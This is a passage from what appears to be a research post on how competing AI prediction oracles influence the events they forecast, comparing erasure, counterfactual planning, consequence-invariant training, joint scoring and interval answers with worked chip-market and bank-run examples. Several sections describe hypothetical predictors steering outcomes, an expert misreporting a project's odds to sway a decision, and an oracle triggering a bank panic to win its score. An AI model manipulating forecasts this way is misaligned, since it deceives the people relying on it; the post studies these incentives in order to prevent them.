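This is well below the 198 that two oracles give with independent erasures, because buyers who have something to read don't all switch to the competitor. The benefit shrinks as more companies join, and with ten the answer is about 193.

The stand-in can be tested in practice, although Hudson and Treutlein don't propose this. On 1% of occasions, chosen at random, a company could publish the stand-in's forecast, hide the oracle's, and later score the oracle on the outcome. But if the company labels the stand-in, many readers will go to the competitor, and the forecast moves back towards 198. If it doesn't, it knowingly presents a worse forecast as its best one.

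A stand-in that always forecasts 10% can't by itself prevent the panic at the bank. One published forecast of 50% or more starts it, so if the other company's oracle answers 98%, people panic whether or not they read the stand-in. Hudson and Treutlein also warn against letting the oracle influence the choice of stand-in.

### Returning a blank from every copy

The proposal to delete the output of every process that shares the oracle's logical structure goes further, because it also covers processes on other machines. The oracle predicts what would happen if its own algorithm returned a blank wherever it ran.

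The commenter who proposed this argued by induction that any number of such oracles would be safe. A single oracle is safe because it forecasts a world where nobody gets its answer. The induction step assumes that any group of n − 1 oracles is safe and adds one more. The new oracle forecasts a world where its algorithm returns a blank, which leaves only the other n − 1. Those are safe by assumption, so the forecast world is safe too. The same reasoning applies to each of the others, so the group of n is safe.

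In the chip market, the result depends on the other oracle's design. If it is a copy, the blank applies to both and each answers 100. If it has a different design but knows about the blank, it behaves like a lone oracle and answers 100. People read that answer, the price rises to 150, and the first oracle answers 150. Adding an oracle with a third design would raise the forecasts to 175. So the induction rules out circular influence but doesn't produce the baseline, because oracles "on their own" still publish forecasts.

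The induction also assumes that the other oracle predicts the blank, which another commenter questioned. The proposer answered that the deletion would also apply to other systems' attempts to predict the oracle. That works if oracle 2 predicts oracle 1 by running something like its algorithm, since this run would return a blank too. But oracle 2 might instead extrapolate from oracle 1's past forecasts. That method runs nothing equivalent to oracle 1's algorithm, so oracle 2 would not predict the blank. If both oracles predict each other this way, each answers 100 + 0.5 × o, and the forecast is 200.

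| What each oracle imagines | Forecast with two oracles |
|---|---|
| An erasure hides its own answer, with independent 1% draws | 198 |
| Nobody can build or read any oracle | 100 |
| A stand-in forecasts 120 in its place | 173 |
| A stand-in forecasts 120 in place of both oracles | 160 |
| Its algorithm returns a blank, and the other oracle is a copy | 100 |
| Its algorithm returns a blank, and a differently built oracle knows | 150 |
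| Its algorithm returns a blank, and a differently built oracle doesn't know | 200 |

The proposal therefore works best for many copies of one model, where a single company could hide all the answers together anyway. For competitors with different designs, whether it works depends on how their oracles predict each other. The proposal also requires defining when two processes are the same computation, which the proposer admitted might be hard to do formally.

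### Erasing answers only inside the oracle's model

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman treats the oracle as an agent whose only possible action is to display text on a screen. The oracle uses two models. The learning world represents what actually happens, and the system learns there from its observations. The planning world is a copy altered so that people always see a blank screen. The oracle looks for the text that would best predict the outcome in the planning world, then displays it to real people.

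Holtman repeats Armstrong and O'Rorke's warning about people who consult a second oracle when the first one's screen is blank. If only one company's screen is blank in the planning world, the design has the same problem as erasure. But the planning world is a model, and its designer can change other things in it. OpenAI could blank DeepMind's screen in its own planning world without asking DeepMind, and neither company would have to hide a real forecast. OpenAI's oracle would then answer 100, if the model is accurate.

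An accurate model is hard to get because the learning system has to predict how people behave when the screen is blank, and if the company always publishes, its records contain no blank screens. Extrapolating from rounds where people read a forecast can produce large errors. Suppose the system has records of 25 rounds in which the published forecasts varied by about 5 around 198, and each price also varied randomly by about 20. Even if the system knew that the price depends linearly on the forecast, and that a blank screen has the same effect as a forecast of zero, its estimate of the price without forecasts would typically be off by about 158. With 25 real erasures, the typical error would be 4.

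Holtman suggests a better source of data, the occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question. Someone who asked about wheat and read a wheat forecast learned nothing about chips, so the effect on the chip market is the same as if the screen had been blank. These records take no extra work to collect, but they could be unrepresentative, because people probably ask about chips when the chip market is unsettled and about wheat when it is calm. To estimate a world where both companies are silent, OpenAI would also need weeks when DeepMind's oracle published nothing about chips, and such weeks may become rare once both oracles are popular.

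### Training with no signal from consequences

Bengio and colleagues leave a forecast's influence in the world that the predictor describes, but they want training to give the predictor no incentive to use that influence. Their system estimates the probability of a statement from a fixed dataset. They call its training consequence-invariant, meaning that the objective, the updates, and the choice of which version to keep must not reward a predictor for what happens when people use its answers. The predictor can still learn to predict those consequences.

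The formal definition requires that swapping two futures make no difference to training if they were equally likely before anyone deployed the predictor. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward move makes itself true. A predictor could use such forecasts to steer the number to a target such as +10. But a predictor that treats up and down symmetrically would have to steer just as strongly towards −10 from the mirror-image positions, so it can't reliably reach +10 from everywhere. The symmetry doesn't prevent it from steering to zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged.

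Training could also produce a harmful predictor by accident, and the paper's second argument is that such accidents are rare. The designers name a harmful event H and add a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of H too much compared with releasing nothing. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it raises the odds of H above a set limit despite the guardrail. The authors argue that a predictor would have to underestimate danger repeatedly and in a coordinated way to cause this kind of harm.

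They sort predictors into bands with similar training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. Then, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

To illustrate how small R might be, the paper describes a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgments for each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

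The paper notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and independence is doing nearly all the work in that number. If one predictor in a million had a single misconception that caused all 10,000 errors, R would be at least one in a million. The theorem itself is simple algebra once C and R are given, so the argument depends on these assumptions:

- Dangerous predictors are rare in every band, including among fairly accurate predictors.
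- Training doesn't happen to concentrate on them, even though nothing rewards it for doing so.
- Nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the predictor towards harm.
- The ideal predictor would itself be safe behind the guardrail, even if many individually acceptable answers add up.

Nobody can compute C or R directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

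### Two guardrails at one bank

Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single predictor and leave interactions between several predictors to future work. The bank example shows why this gap matters. Suppose H is a bank run. If a lone system is about to announce a 99% chance of a run, its guardrail compares the 99% chance of a run after the announcement with the 10% chance without it. The announcement would multiply the odds of a run by 891, so the system withholds the forecast.

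Now suppose two companies each have such a system, and both systems are about to announce 99%. If only one forecast is withheld, people still read the other and panic. Each guardrail correctly calculates that withholding its own system's forecast would change nothing, so both forecasts go out. Neither predictor counts as dangerous under the paper's definition, which also compares using one predictor with keeping that predictor silent. The bank run therefore still happens, even if both predictors are honest and the theorem is true.

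The design does make it harder for the panic to start. When several forecasts would each come true if announced, the surrounding program must choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit, and those rules may select the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. If the other company is announcing 10%, a system can truthfully announce either 10% or 99%, and this rule selects 10%. If the other company has already announced 99%, no calm forecast would come true. The guardrail could instead compare the announcement with silence from both companies, but it would then have to estimate a situation that neither company can create alone.

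Consequence-invariant training can't replace erasure for a company that wants baseline forecasts. Under the paper's rule, a released forecast should still be correct after people have read it, which in the chip market means forecasting 200. The company could instead ask the predictor what the price would be if the company itself released nothing, but with a second company announcing 200, the honest answer would still be 200.

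### Scoring competing predictors against each other

A different approach uses a second predictor as part of the solution. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) considers someone who must choose an action and asks an expert system what would happen under each option. An expert scored on accuracy has an incentive to steer the decision towards the most predictable option. Hudson shows that scoring several experts jointly, so that one's gain is another's loss, removes this incentive.

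For example, suppose a director is choosing between project A, with a 60% chance of success, and project B, with a 5% chance. If a lone expert reports both chances honestly, the director picks A and the expert's expected squared error is 0.24. If the expert instead claims that A is certain to fail but reports B honestly, the director picks B. The expert's expected squared error is then only 0.0475, and the false claim about A is never tested.

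With two experts, the reward for expert 1 is

S(F, o₁) − S(F, o₂),

where F is the result of the chosen project and o₁ and o₂ are the experts' forecasts for it. Suppose expert 2 is honest and expert 1 claims that A can't succeed. If the director picks A anyway, expert 1 has an expected error of 0.60 against expert 2's 0.24, so it loses. If the director picks B, both have given the same forecast of 5% and neither gains. Whatever the director does, no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, so expert 1 can't beat an honest opponent by changing the decision.

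Hudson also proves that this zero-sum arrangement is the only one that works, that it can be implemented efficiently, and that it still applies when the decision is partly random. In a toy environment, zero-sum training made forecasts more accurate and decisions better, and could remove manipulative behaviour the predictors had already learned. Because the two experts' rewards always add up to zero, they also have no common interest of the kind behind Armstrong's exchange of favours.

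My simple argument for the director's case assumes that the experts are equally well informed. If one expert knows much more than the other about project B, it gains by steering the director towards B, where its lead is larger. A commenter on an earlier version suggested using two instances of one model and making small random changes to each one's input, so that neither has a predictable advantage. Another commenter pointed out that the design resembles a prediction market on each possible action, but without a subsidy. Subsidising the market would mean scoring traders against an initial forecast. If that forecast were worse for one action than another, traders would again prefer one action.

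The result covers decisions where the forecasts matter because of the action someone chooses. The same scoring can backfire when forecasts are published to thousands of readers. Suppose two oracles publish forecasts about the bank and earn the difference between their scores. If both announce 10%, neither gains. If one switches to 99%, it starts a panic, its own forecast comes true, and its opponent's forecast of 10% is badly wrong. The switch earns it about 0.79. The other oracle would then do best to announce 99% too. This scoring therefore gives each oracle an incentive to start the panic alone, which it didn't have with independent erasures.

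The bank's regulator could avoid this by treating publication as the action. Both experts would privately estimate the chance of a run for each possible announcement, including none, and the regulator would then choose among them. This works for one regulator with two experts, but if another company is already publishing 98%, the experts will correctly report a 99% chance of a run for every option. They have no motive to cause the panic, but they can't give the regulator a way to prevent it.

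Training is another open problem. A commenter on *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* doubts that training only on data where predictions have no effect can produce incentives that carry over as intended to situations where predictions do have an effect.

### Answering with a range

Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence events, and objects only to letting the oracle choose between forecasts that would each come true if announced. The founder's oracle could announce 10%, 80% or 90%, and any rule it used to choose might hide a preference. Heitzig's oracle would instead report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule that leaves it no choice.

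It isn't enough to ask for a set that contains whatever happens after people read it. The set containing only 10% passes this test, but so does the set containing only 90%. They have nothing in common, so there is no smallest set that passes and the oracle would still have to choose. Heitzig therefore requires more. A reader may narrow the set down and act on any part of it, and the results of doing so must make up exactly the original set:

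C = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }.

Here f(C′) is the probability of the event if people act on C′. The empty subset, which represents an oracle that gives no answer, also counts, so the baseline always belongs to C.

The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists. It applies because enlarging C adds subsets and so can only add results. In a simple case, one can build the set by starting with the baseline, adding what happens when people read it, and repeating that step until nothing new appears.

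The result is especially simple if the answer has to be an interval. Heitzig assumes that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and never falls when the forecast rises, and that announcing an interval never leads to an outcome beyond those that its individual values would produce. The smallest interval then runs from the baseline to the self-fulfilling forecast that repeated asking would reach. For the founder, it starts at 40%, grows to 31–40%, then 23–40%, and ends at 10–40%. For a lone chip oracle, it is 100 to 200. If buyers act on the midpoint of 150, the price is 175, which is inside the interval.

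The founder's interval leaves out 80% and 90%, because asking repeatedly, starting from 40%, never leads to them. Heitzig also describes a version that must include every self-fulfilling forecast, which gives 10–90%. The designers choose between the two versions. In a more complicated calculation, wide ranges unsettle the founder and the answer needn't be an interval. The smallest set then runs from 10% to about 26%, with scattered single values up to 40%.

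A correct interval may still be useless. On the road that drivers avoid when they expect a jam, the baseline chance of a jam is 100%, and announcing 100% reduces it to zero. The smallest correct interval is therefore 0–100%, which gives drivers no information.

### Two ranges at once

Heitzig's analysis deals with one oracle. With two, the problem is again what happens when one gives no answer. Suppose each chip oracle reports an interval, and buyers average the two midpoints, or use just one if the other interval is missing. If oracle 2's midpoint is m and oracle 1 gives no answer, the price is 100 + 0.5 × m, which is now oracle 1's baseline. If oracle 1 announces p, the price is 100 + 0.25 × p + 0.25 × m, which equals p when p = (400 + m)/3. Oracle 1's interval runs between its baseline and this value of p.

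By symmetry, its midpoint must also be m:

m = ½ × [100 + 0.5 × m + (400 + m)/3], so m = 200.

Both ends of the interval are then 200, so two oracles each answer exactly 200, where a lone oracle would answer "100 to 200". Readers no longer get the baseline, or the range that would have shown them the forecast's influence.

The choice that Heitzig wanted to remove comes back in the founder's case. Suppose two oracles both report exactly 90%, and investors average what they read. If either oracle gave no answer, investors would still read 90% from the other and it would still come true, so 90% is the smallest consistent set for each. The same reasoning applies if both report exactly 10%. The rule leaves each oracle no discretion, but it doesn't determine which pair of answers they give.

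One could repair this by applying the rule to both answers together. The joint baseline would be the outcome if neither oracle answered. Each set would have to contain this baseline and the result of every combination of a part of one set with a part of the other. The Knaster–Tarski theorem still applies, since enlarging either set can only add results. In the chip market, both oracles would again answer "100 to 200", and in the founder's case both would answer "10% to 40%".

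Both companies have to use the joint rule for this repair to work, but they don't have to hide anything at the same time. If one company keeps publishing an ordinary forecast that doesn't depend on the other's, the second company can treat that forecast like any other fact about the market when making its own. If each adjusts its forecast to the other's, they are back at 200.

Each oracle would also need a good estimate of what people do when both oracles are silent. Heitzig lists a version of this problem as an open question, because outcomes follow only the answers that an oracle publishes. Occasionally erasing an answer for real would provide some of the missing data, but only erasing both answers together would show what happens when both oracles are silent.
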